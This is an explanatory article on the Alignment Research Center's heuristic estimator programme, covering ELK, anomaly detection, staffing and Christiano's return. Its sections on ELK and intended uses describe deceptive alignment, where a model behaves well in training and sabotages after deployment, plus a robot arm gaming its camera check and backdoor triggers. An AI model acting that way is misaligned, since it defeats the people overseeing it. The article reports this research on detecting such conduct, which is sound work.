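# The Alignment Research Center's heuristic estimator programme after Paul Christiano left in 2024

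## What the programme was when Christiano left

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, founded it in 2021 and worked there until April 2024, when he left for the US AI Safety Institute. He returned in the summer of 2026. From 2022 on, ARC put most of its effort into finding a way to estimate what a neural network will do without running it on a great many inputs or having to prove anything. A neural network is a long calculation whose details depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and ARC wanted to make its estimates by reasoning from those weights.

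The work was deliberately almost all theoretical. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejects an algorithm once its staff can think of any plausible way it could eventually fail, so it discards most candidates before anyone writes code. ARC admits that it may therefore never consider a method that works only because real networks happen to have some convenient structure.

### The diamond and the cameras

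ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), set out the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In its example, developers train a model to predict what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show, then search for plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but under others a robber swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras, and the footage looks the same. To predict the footage correctly, the model may well have to represent the tampering internally, but it outputs only the footage, which shows a diamond.

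The obvious remedy is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" But people can supply correct answers only for cases they can judge. In those cases, a reporter that states the facts gives the same answers as one that states what a person watching the footage would believe, so the training data cannot separate them. ARC wants the first kind, which it calls a direct translator, and fears getting the second, a human simulator. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the ELK work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

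Such a map may not always exist. *core assumptions of elk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that ARC lets the predictor's concepts be arbitrarily alien while also assuming that the predictor has something recognisable as "the diamond", and that the problem has no solution without this overlap. The everyday version of the worry is easier to accept. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's work, Neyman (2023) recalls a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

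By late 2022 ARC had settled on one approach, which Christiano described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The plan was to collect many situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there, and work out why the model, given its weights, predicts a diamond in those situations. Then, on a new input, ARC would check whether the model predicts a diamond for the same reason. This requires a notion of "reason" precise enough for a computer to use, and Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate one.

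### Estimates that an argument can change

The candidate came from mathematics, where people routinely estimate things they cannot prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, begin with twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number x up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as unrelated, the probability of both is about 1/(ln N)², which gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. This multiplication relies on a default assumption, not a theorem. The assumption, called the presumption of independence, is that E[XY] equals E[X]·E[Y], where E is the average, until an argument shows how X and Y are related. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated the rule in 2012, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not claim it was new. They wanted an algorithm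 that would apply it.

They called that algorithm a heuristic estimator. It takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of heuristic arguments, which support a numerical estimate without proving it, and returns a best estimate of Y based on those arguments. The notation G(Y | π), where G is the estimator and π is an argument, comes from Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They also stress that G does not generate its own arguments, so its estimate is only as sophisticated as the arguments it is given.

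For example, suppose three bits a, b and c are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and G has to estimate how often (a AND b) AND (a AND c) equals 1. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so a AND b equals 1 a quarter of the time, and so does a AND c. Without further information, G treats the two halves as independent and returns 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Now suppose G is given an argument pointing out that both halves share the bit a. When a is 0, both halves are 0. When a is 1, the halves reduce to b and c, which are independent and both equal 1 a quarter of the time. G should therefore revise its estimate to 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. This is exactly right, since the whole expression equals 1 in only one of the eight equally likely settings, the one where all three bits are 1.

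In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues proposed circuits of this kind as a test bed. One example has three inputs and two AND gates that share an input. The AND gates feed a final XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Presuming independence at every gate gives a probability of 30/64 for an output of 1, but the true probability is 16/64. Nobody can track every correlation in a circuit with millions of gates, so π becomes a kind of advice about which ones to follow. ARC also calls π an explanation. It has to be formal, but people don't need to be able to read it, which matters if they turn out to have no words for the structure inside a large network.

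Corrections can adjust a heuristic estimate slightly or overturn it completely. If x is odd, x + 2 is odd too and therefore more likely to be prime; this and similar adjustments raise the twin-prime estimate by about 30%. The same naive reasoning predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, until someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. Under the presumption of independence, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ almost surely has solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The correction comes from an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. A careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise in this way from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. The probability that G outputs covers only bad luck, not the chance that everyone has missed an argument like this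 one. Anyone who wants to rely on G for safety needs another source of reassurance on that point, presumably a very thorough search for arguments.

### How this differs from proof and from sampling

A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, then accepts the statement, rejects it or stays silent. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, which later arguments can change. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted estimators to respect proofs, so that if an argument π proves that Y lies between two bounds, the estimate G(Y | π) does too. But it did not want to depend on proofs, for reasons it explains in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A proof about a network has to allow for every way in which the parts might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question, and assume the worst about each, so the bounds it guarantees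 become loose. It is also notoriously hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed, though everyone would guess that a tenth of them are zeros.

Work on a very small network gives some evidence for this. With ARC's support, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on an algorithmic task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds unless they used more of the network's structure. Later in 2024, after Christiano had left, an ARC draft followed roughly the same analysis but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy. This supports the claim that proof is wasteful, but the draft relied on an analysis that people had already worked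 out for a toy model, and it doesn't show whether anyone could find such an explanation for a large network.

Developers now learn about networks mostly by sampling, also called Monte Carlo, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Its great strength, as Christiano and colleagues conceded in 2022, is that no overlooked consideration can invalidate the result. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is more convincing than a heuristic estimate of nearly 1.

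Sampling works poorly for rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but for many circuits a heuristic argument can do it with exponentially less computation. The paper's example is whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, output all zeros. There are far too many inputs to try. If we presume that the output bits are independent and unbiased, and that different inputs give independent results, the probability that such an input exists is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

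ARC cared at least as much that a heuristic argument should show why a circuit's output is usually 1, though it could not define what that required. Sampling doesn't show why, since it gives the same answer when someone has cryptographically hidden the circuit's workings, and so can't depend on understanding them. ARC called the reasoning it wanted deductive, meaning that it goes from the circuit's definition forward to its behaviour, whereas sampling observes some behaviour and infers that the rest will be similar. But ARC's own definition of a heuristic estimator allows sampling. Forbidding randomness doesn't solve the problem, because a program can test inputs from a fixed list that merely looks random, which reveals no more about the circuit than random sampling does. In 2022, therefore, ARC's whole reason for preferring its method to sampling, outside the rare-event cases, rested on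 an informal distinction.

### Three intended uses

Christiano, Neyman and Xu presented heuristic arguments as a middle ground between interpretability research and formal verification, two existing ways of checking a network. Interpretability research tries to help people understand what a network is doing, and may fail if the network doesn't work in terms people can understand. Formal verification doesn't require human understanding, but it does require certainty. Heuristic arguments would require neither. ARC had three uses in mind for them.

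Low probability estimation means estimating how often a network produces an output too rare to appear in a feasible number of samples. Let M be the network and C a checker that returns 1 when M's output is catastrophic. The task is to estimate the average of C(M(x)) over the inputs x that M will receive. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of a later visit, gives an example. Tests might show that a model does something terrible at most once in a million inputs, which is not enough assurance if billions of people will use it for years. Suppose that catastrophe requires three separate conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. If they are independent, the risk is below 10⁻³⁰. As with the shared bit a, the estimate depends on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the risk could be as high as 10⁻¹⁰.

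Mechanistic anomaly detection generalises the plan for the diamond. It flags an input on which a network gives a normal-looking output for an abnormal internal reason. The method first finds an explanation π from which G correctly estimates that the network's average loss, the standard measure of its error, is low on the training data. π then captures why the network does well there. On a new input, G estimates the loss from π alone. If G estimates a high loss but the network does well, the network is succeeding for some reason that π does not contain, and the system raises an alarm. For example, if a robber swaps in a fake diamond between two frames of video, the picture looks the same, but the usual explanation, that light keeps bouncing off the same stable object, no longer applies.

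Safe distillation assumes that developers have a trusted slow network and an untrusted fast one, and that the two behave alike on the training data. The developers find a π that explains why the two agree. On a new input they run only the fast network, then use G to estimate the slow network's output from π and a record of the fast network's internal computation. If the reason for the agreement still holds, the estimate matches the fast network's output. If it doesn't, the estimate can differ, which gives the developers a usable answer, whereas anomaly detection would only flag the input.

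All of this was meant to help with deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other aim but behaves well in training because it is in training. The Alignment Research Center's post on anomaly detection gives the example of a video-prediction model whose real aim is to maximise the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately, because otherwise the developers would change or discard it, so tests show nothing wrong. Once deployed, it deliberately gives wrong answers that help a robot rebellion. Christiano hoped that the two behaviours would have different explanations even though they use the same parts of the model. In training, the answers would vary with the model's beliefs while its decision to answer honestly stayed fixed, and after deployment they would vary with its strategy.

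The distinction may not be so clean. If scheming produced the good behaviour in training, then scheming is part of the normal reason for that behaviour, and a later betrayal might not look abnormal. Christiano raised the opposite problem. If the vault's model is trained only on days when nobody attempts a robbery, a clever new defence against a robber may look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras. He sketched a fix that uses two sensors (a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond) and looks for the latest event that both depend on, which should be the diamond's presence in the vault. ARC had mostly set that fix aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

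### April 2024

In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the Alignment Research Center lists its significant publications. Only three entries date from before Christiano left: the ELK report, the 2022 paper, and a group of blog posts from late 2022 that includes the one on anomaly detection. The list then has a gap of well over a year. Christiano had hoped in the late-2022 posts to publish an improved algorithm soon, but the list doesn't include one. He also divided ARC's theoretical work into three problems. ARC spent about a third of its research on defining heuristic arguments and another third on using them to detect anomalies. The remaining problem was finding explanations for a given network, which he wrote had a good chance of proving impossible, by this plan or any other.

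"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) listed six properties that a heuristic estimator should have. Given a constant, the estimator should return that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs. Its estimates should not change when irrelevant arguments are added, or when relevant ones are repeated or reordered. It should also presume independence. Christiano and his coauthors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they could state two of them (ignoring irrelevant arguments and presuming independence) only informally.

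Reasonable-looking rules for G can fail on simple cases. One such rule is to answer with the midpoint of the best proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but are too complicated to prove anything more about. Each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) provably lies between 0 and 1, so G estimates each at 1/2, and the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products must equal 1 and the rest 0, so their sum is provably 1, and G estimates the sum itself as 1. ARC's best attempt, a method called cumulant propagation, could return probabilities below 0 or above 1, and ARC called it inadequate.

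Christiano and his co-authors also knew that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with no reason to favour either, so that G estimates A + B + C as 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate has moved the wrong way. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed, and the paper shows that letting two sides take turns presenting arguments doesn't prevent this. The co-authors thought the problem affected only badly behaved quantities. They wrote that if it also affected ordinary ones, it would call the entire project into question.

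The programme rested on the conjecture that some deductive estimator is sound, meaning that for every true mathematical statement there is an argument that keeps its estimated probability above zero. In plainer words, no pattern in mathematics holds by sheer coincidence. ARC needed something like this because any method based on reasons would fail on a network that behaved in a certain way for no reason. As suggestive evidence, ARC's researchers sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could give a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They were assessing their own arguments without a formal standard for a good one, and they told readers not to take the figure too seriously. They did not expect anyone to be able to prove the soundness conjecture for an interesting estimator.

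When Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu for the podcast AXRP in July 2023, ARC still hoped that the formalisation would produce a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, which appeared in March 2024, a month before Christiano left, Eric Neyman wrote that he and his colleagues were still seeking a unified framework for heuristic estimates. In a paper that October, Christiano and colleagues still defined a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm, and a footnote dates Christiano's share of the work to before April.

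## Who led and staffed ARC from 2024 to 2026

Christiano left for a government job that had little to do with heuristic estimators. The US Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute on 16 April 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. A U.S. Department of Commerce press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, lists his duties as designing and running tests of the most advanced AI models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and helping to write guidance on such tests and on reducing the models' risks. His NIST staff profile, *Paul Christiano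 (Fed)* (2024), dates from the day after his appointment. Such tests examine what a model does when it is run, so his new job relied on the kind of evidence that ARC was trying to go beyond.

According to NIST, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On his website, Christiano describes himself as a former technical lead of both.

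### The team he left

In the summer of 2023, when ARC published the job advert *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, Christiano led its theory team, and the only other permanent members were Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton. Up to three temporary researchers worked with them at any one time. People mostly worked on problems alone, but each checked in with a research adviser perhaps twice a week.

ARC also had a larger team at the time, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Christiano had launched that work too. Before he joined the government, ARC spun the team out as a separate organisation, now called Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), so only the theorists remained at ARC when he left.

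Hilton became executive director at some point between April 2024 and December 2025, when MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, a profile on the website of a training programme for AI safety researchers, already listed him in the post. It is unclear whether he took over as soon as Christiano left. He had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), scaling laws and interpretability, and he has a doctorate in set theory.

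### Hiring and the changing roster

ARC paused hiring in January 2024, three months before Christiano's appointment, and expected to reopen in the second half of the year. It paused again in April 2025, expecting to reopen around August. By December 2025 it was recruiting, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, written by a physicist, encouraged readers to apply.

The Alignment Research Center's reopened advert, *Researcher*, is for people who can start by the end of 2026. It gives the team's size as five permanent members and up to four temporary ones. ARC may have written that figure earlier, because the advert links only to research from 2024 or before and does not mention the new target ARC adopted in 2025. As in 2023, most salaries range from $150,000 to $400,000, and the selection process consists of a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, a phone call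 and a day on site.

ARC changed how it describes the work in its job advert. ARC no longer mentions twice-weekly meetings with an adviser, and now says a typical researcher spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with others. It also added machine learning to its list of fields where it runs into concrete problems, which already included mathematics and theoretical computer science. Both changes would make sense for a group that had lost its senior theorist and begun running more experiments, but a job advert is weak evidence of how researchers spend their time.

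Most people join ARC by visiting first. In 2023, ARC expected to offer full-time jobs to about half of its visiting researchers. On a later hiring page, it offers visits year-round, usually for ten weeks, and sets a much higher bar for people applying directly for permanent jobs. The physicist's visit in late 2025 lasted only two weeks. ARC's staff gave him small research problems suited to his training in statistical physics. He found that ARC ran much like a university computer science lab, with regular meetings about whatever was holding a project up. He wrote that he spent his days arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard over hard combinatorics.

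Mike Winer, who invited him, joined ARC gradually. In December 2025 Winer was a postdoctoral physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and was officially affiliated with ARC. By May 2026 he was on ARC's list of researchers, and in September ARC listed him as full-time.

The table compares the 2023 advert with ARC's team page on two later dates. A dash means ARC did not list the person among its permanent staff or researchers.

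| Person | Summer 2023 | 17 May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Team leader | – | Researcher and executive director |
| Jacob Hilton | Permanent member | Researcher | Researcher |
| Mark Xu | Permanent member | Outside collaborator | – |
| Victor Lecomte | – | Researcher | Researcher |
| Eric Neyman | – | Researcher | – |
| George Robinson | – | Researcher | – |
| Mike Winer | – | Researcher | Researcher |
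| Wilson Wu | – | Researcher | Researcher |

By May 2026 Hilton was the only one of the three permanent members from 2023 still on the research staff. The other five had become permanent since then, although Neyman had first come as an intern in 2022. So the programme's continuity depended heavily on Hilton and on whatever the newcomers had learned from papers and older colleagues. The team doubled from three to six in Christiano's absence, then fell to five in the months when he came back and Neyman and Robinson dropped off the staff list.

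People not listed in the table also did some of the work. ARC introduces David Matolcsi on its blog as a former researcher who wrote a series of posts about obstacles facing the programme. A later post by Hilton covers work by researchers, visitors and collaborators, including Matolcsi, Zihao Chen, George Robinson, Jacob Stavrianos, Jiawei Li and Michael Sklar. Of these, only Robinson was on the May 2026 list. A count of permanent staff therefore understates how many people worked on ARC's problems, though ARC did not necessarily employ everyone named in its posts.

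### Money

The 2023 figures in ARC's tax filings include the evaluations team, so the filings wrongly make ARC look as though it collapsed after that year. According to Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, which draws on the filings of US nonprofits, ARC had 28 employees in 2023, took in $10.04 million, spent $6.27 million and finished the year with assets of $7.41 million. The largest grant Cause IQ itemises, $1.846 million from the charity Founders Pledge, was specifically for the evaluations team. Effective Ventures, another charity, gave $1.5 million for general support, and the Good Ventures Foundation gave $1.25 million for alignment research. Good Ventures had given only $265,000 the year before, according to Granted's *Alignment Research Center*.

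ARC then gave METR $4,553,935, which it recorded as a "program spin-off". Kindora, a database of grantmakers, dates the payment to 2025, while Grantable, a similar service, places it in the 2024 filing. The 2024 date looks right because ARC's assets fell by half that year, to $3.7 million. Granted lists the same asset figure and revenue of $5.2 million. These figures imply that ARC's spending in 2024 was close to $9 million, about half of which was the payment to METR.

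The remaining money was enough for a group of this size. ARC's assets at the end of 2024 would have covered nearly two years of salaries for five researchers at the top of its advertised range, at a total of $2 million a year, before rent, taxes and other staff. Christiano's departure didn't reduce salary costs, since he took no pay in 2023. Lucido Data's *Alignment Research Center* lists about $299,000 for Hilton and $225,000 for Xu that year. Grantable's data stop at 2024, so they don't show how ARC is paying for the growth Christiano has planned since his return. ARC had money for prizes in 2026, when it and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve ARC's estimation methods, with at least $100,000 on offer.

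### How absent Christiano was

Christiano's name appears on three of ARC's four main papers from 2024 to 2026. The paper on iterated expectations and *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* both came out in the autumn after he left. The latter studies hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The third is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which gives a way to estimate a random network's average output without running the network. The fourth paper, on the probability of rare outputs in language models, came out in the same autumn as the first two and does not carry his name.

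| Date | Paper | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Backdoor defence | Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Mark Xu |
| October 2024 | Iterated expectations | Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Andrea Lincoln, Eric Neyman, Mark Xu |
| October 2024 | Rare outputs | Gabriel Wu, Jacob Hilton |
| May 2026 | Random networks, by Wu and colleagues | Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Michael Winer, George Robinson, Jacob Hilton, Paul Christiano |

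Christiano is listed first on both papers because their author lists are alphabetical, as is usual in mathematics. He did his work on the iterated-expectations paper before he left ARC. The backdoor paper appeared only five months after he left, so he may have done much of his work on it before leaving too. Neither paper is good evidence that he was still doing research at ARC while he worked for the government.

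The rare-outputs paper is the clearest case of ARC finishing something without Christiano. Its first author, Gabriel Wu, is not the Wilson Wu who is listed first on the 2026 paper. The paper was the most experimental of the three from 2024, and it studied low probability estimation, a use ARC already had in mind for its estimators.

The record is less clear for the next big step, the change of target in 2025. In his post explaining the change, Neyman said that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there. Christiano was then working for the government, and Hilton or someone else at ARC was running the organisation. If Neyman was right, the programme did more than just continue. But he was praising his own team's work, and a post with one author isn't evidence of who had the ideas. Hilton's later post on the work of Chen, Robinson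 and others is also inconclusive. Hilton doesn't name Christiano as a contributor or thank him for comments, but Christiano could still have talked to any of the people Hilton does name or thank.

The May 2026 paper, however, suggests that Christiano probably returned to ARC's research before he returned to lead the organisation. Four people share first authorship, and Hilton and Christiano are joint senior authors, a position that usually goes to a project's supervisors. Christiano gives an ARC email address, but he was the only one of the six authors not on ARC's list of researchers that month. Hilton, introducing the result on the forum LessWrong, also describes it as joint work with Christiano and the other four. An old email address doesn't prove that ARC employed him, and the paper doesn't date his contribution. Even so, it would be odd to credit him as a senior author for advice he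 gave more than two years earlier, on a problem that ARC took up after he left.

The paper also builds on Christiano's own work, since its method is a much-improved version of cumulant propagation, from his 2022 paper with Neyman and Xu. His successors kept the idea, repaired it, and got it to beat sampling on one kind of network.

Christiano's absence from ARC was real but incomplete. From April 2024 he had a demanding job elsewhere, and others ran ARC, hired its staff and wrote up its change of direction. But at some point before May 2026 he contributed to its central technical result, so that result is at best weak evidence that the programme could continue without him.

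### The return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director by the third week of July 2026, and probably after the start of June. A copy of MATS's profile *Paul Christiano* stored on 3 June describes him as a technical adviser at CAISI who "previously ran" ARC, though a profile can stay out of date for months. He had therefore already stopped being CAISI's technical lead, unless the profile used titles loosely. His own website listed him as ARC's executive director by about 22 July. His announcement, *Returning to ARC*, was online by 4 August, and MATS had updated its profile by 19 August.

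Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano wrote that he would focus mainly on advancing ARC's research agenda for the next six months, and that ARC would probably grow quickly. By September he was also president and one of three board members. The others were Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, another AI safety group in the same building. Kyle Scott was treasurer, and Harshita Khera, who handles operations, was secretary.

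Christiano advertised two jobs that did not involve doing the mathematics. A chief of staff would take over nearly everything except research direction, including hiring, fundraising and communications. An automation lead would build tools so that AI systems could do more of ARC's technical work, and would secure access to models and computing power. ARC's researchers already used AI heavily, and Christiano wanted ARC to automate itself as quickly as possible. Advertising the automation job was a firmer commitment than ARC's undated hiring page, which invites expressions of interest from automation engineers but says ARC has no timeline for hiring any. The announcement is less clear about researchers, because Christiano says near the top that ARC is hiring them but at the end that the next round will open within a few months.

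Christiano could have worked on almost anything in AI safety, but he returned to ARC because he wants it to prepare a backup in case existing methods for aligning and controlling AI fail. He put the chance that they will break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and he thinks many of them would fail together. If very capable models learn to pursue whatever their training rewards, regardless of how developers set up the details, every method that works by adjusting those details would fail at once. He wants ARC to prepare now because he expects people to have little attention to spare once a crisis has begun.

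A commenter objected that existing methods don't even align existing systems, so talking about them scaling up made no sense. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He also volunteered one of the main arguments against his own choice. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, but that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, careful engineering at the large AI companies would do more good than a new theory from ARC.

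### His other posts

Christiano returned to ARC, which lists him as a full-time researcher, but he still works one day a week at CAISI as a special government employee, a category for people who serve the US government part-time or temporarily. He also said he would keep advising governments and AI developers, and might do more of it again later.

In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, where he had led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, and is a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC.

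The appointment came with restrictions on his government work. As an adviser at CAISI, he recuses himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government hired him in 2024 mainly to evaluate models, so his current work there, one day a week, must be quite different. The Foundation announced no similar restriction on his work at ARC. ARC's mathematics is far from affecting any decision about OpenAI's products, but if its methods ever worked on large models, he would be developing a way to check such models while sitting on the board of a company that sells them.

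Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, that he was joining because he thought the danger from AI had become acute. He saw a meaningful risk that AI would soon speed up its own development and that people would permanently lose control of it. He put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make it acceptable. He added that joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

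In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published on 16 November, Patel (2026) introduced Christiano as the head of ARC, speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI. Christiano now said that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. These were rough spoken figures, and he had phrased his September estimate differently, so the two may not be strictly comparable. On these estimates, though, ARC has very little time, and Christiano's work for OpenAI and the government reduces the hours he can give it. The six months he had set aside to focus on ARC's research end in early 2027.

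## Attempts to define a good estimator and to say when explanations exist

After Christiano left, ARC published two pieces of theory that directly addressed its original questions. A paper from October 2024 is about what would make a heuristic estimator good, and a conjecture from early 2025 is about whether the explanations it needs exist. Both date mostly from Christiano's time. ARC did most of the work for the paper in 2023, according to its *Research update*, and formulated the conjecture the same year, according to a note at the top of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. So they are good evidence that ARC could finish and publish old work without him, but not that it was still producing new theory of this kind.

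### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

Two of the six properties from 2022, adding up estimates and respecting proofs, had held up well, but a bad estimator can have both. In his thesis, Neyman described an algorithm for circuits that writes down every constraint these two properties place on its estimates, then uses linear programming to find numbers that meet them all. An uninformative argument can still change its estimates. ARC needed a further condition, and Christiano and colleagues looked for one in how an ideal reasoner changes their mind. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate should raise it today. By analogy, they proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, and called this the principle of unpredictable errors.

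Their running example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, G should estimate each digit as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and so estimate Y as 20 × 4.5 = 90. If G is then given an argument π₁₀₁ proving that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, its estimate should become 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The corresponding digit of √102 is 4, so an argument proving this should bring the estimate back to 90. Once G has all twenty arguments, it should return the true sum, 78.

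The first formal condition, iterated estimation, applies whenever Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set taken from it:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In words, if G has only the arguments in Π′ and must estimate what it would return given all of Π, it should return its current estimate. The digit example satisfies this. Suppose G has no arguments yet and must estimate its output after receiving π₁₀₁. That output will be d + 85.5, where d is the still unknown digit of √101. Since d averages 4.5, the answer is 90, the same as the current estimate.

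An estimator could easily fail this test. For example, after receiving the first digit, d, it might always lower its estimate for each of the other nineteen digits from 4.5 to 4. Its estimate of the total would then change from 90 to d + 76, which averages 80.5. This average drop of 9.5 is predictable before any digit is revealed, so the current estimate should already account for it.

The second condition, error orthogonality, covers errors that depend on something G has already estimated. For any quantities X and Y, and any two sets Π₁ and Π₂ taken from Π, it requires:

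G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is the error that remains after G uses all of Π. The second is an estimate of some other quantity X from part of Π. The condition requires the two to be uncorrelated under G's estimates. If they were correlated, G could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X.

An estimator that returns 20d when given the first digit d, as if all twenty digits were d, passes the first test but fails this one. It passes the first because 20d averages 90. But its error is predictable once d is known. The other nineteen digits still average 4.5 each, so the expected error is (d + 85.5) − 20d, or 85.5 − 19d. On average, the estimate is too low by 85.5 if d is 0 and too high by the same amount if d is 9. If X is the digit itself, the product in the formula averages −156.75 instead of 0. A sensible estimator returns d + 85.5,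 and its expected error is 0 for every d.

The condition that Π₁ and Π₂ come from Π matters. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the outer G is given π₁₀₁ but the two inner estimates use no arguments. The outer G then estimates Y as 90.5 and the error of the inner estimate of Y as 0.5. Multiplying this error by the inner estimate of the digit, 4.5, gives 2.25. This nonzero result is reasonable, because anyone who has learned something new can see errors in an estimate made without it.

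### How this compares with ordinary probability

Both conditions copy laws about conditional expectation. E[Y | H] is the average of a random quantity Y over the cases that fit some information H. If H′ is a coarser version of that information, the parallel looks like this:

| | Conditional expectation | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Future estimates | E[E[Y \| H] \| H′] = E[Y \| H′] | G(G(Y \| Π) \| Π′) = G(Y \| Π′) |
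| Remaining errors | E[(Y − E[Y \| H]) · E[X \| H] \| H′] = 0 | G((Y − G(Y \| Π)) · G(X \| Π₁) \| Π₂) = 0 |

The left-hand column lists theorems that hold for quantities with finite variance. The right-hand column lists properties required of an algorithm that nobody has found. The two columns also involve different kinds of uncertainty. H describes facts that have been observed, while Π describes calculations that G has done. The digits of √101 are not random and could be worked out by hand, so G is uncertain about them only in the sense that it has done some calculations and not others.

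This means that some steps that are trivial in probability can fail for G. In probability, setting X to 1 in the law about errors gives the law about future estimates. For G, the same substitution does not turn error orthogonality into iterated estimation without extra assumptions about how G treats its own outputs inside larger expressions. Even G(2 × 2 | Π) may not equal 4 unless Π includes the multiplication.

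Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016, already assigned probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It gives more weight to programs whose past probabilities have done well as new proofs come in. ARC wanted estimates that follow from the structure of the quantity itself rather than from a track record.

### Why ARC could not use the conditions

Christiano and his coauthors raise two objections to their own conditions. One is that an estimator might satisfy them by cheating. It could check whether the quantity it is estimating has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, return G(Y | Π′). This would satisfy iterated estimation without showing whether the estimator is any good. They leave open whether an estimator could do this and still meet the older requirements about sums and proofs.

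The conditions are also hard to use in a search for G. A helpful condition would fix what G returns for some simple input, but even the simplest equation that follows from these conditions contains G's own code, so it is difficult to use until somebody has written G.

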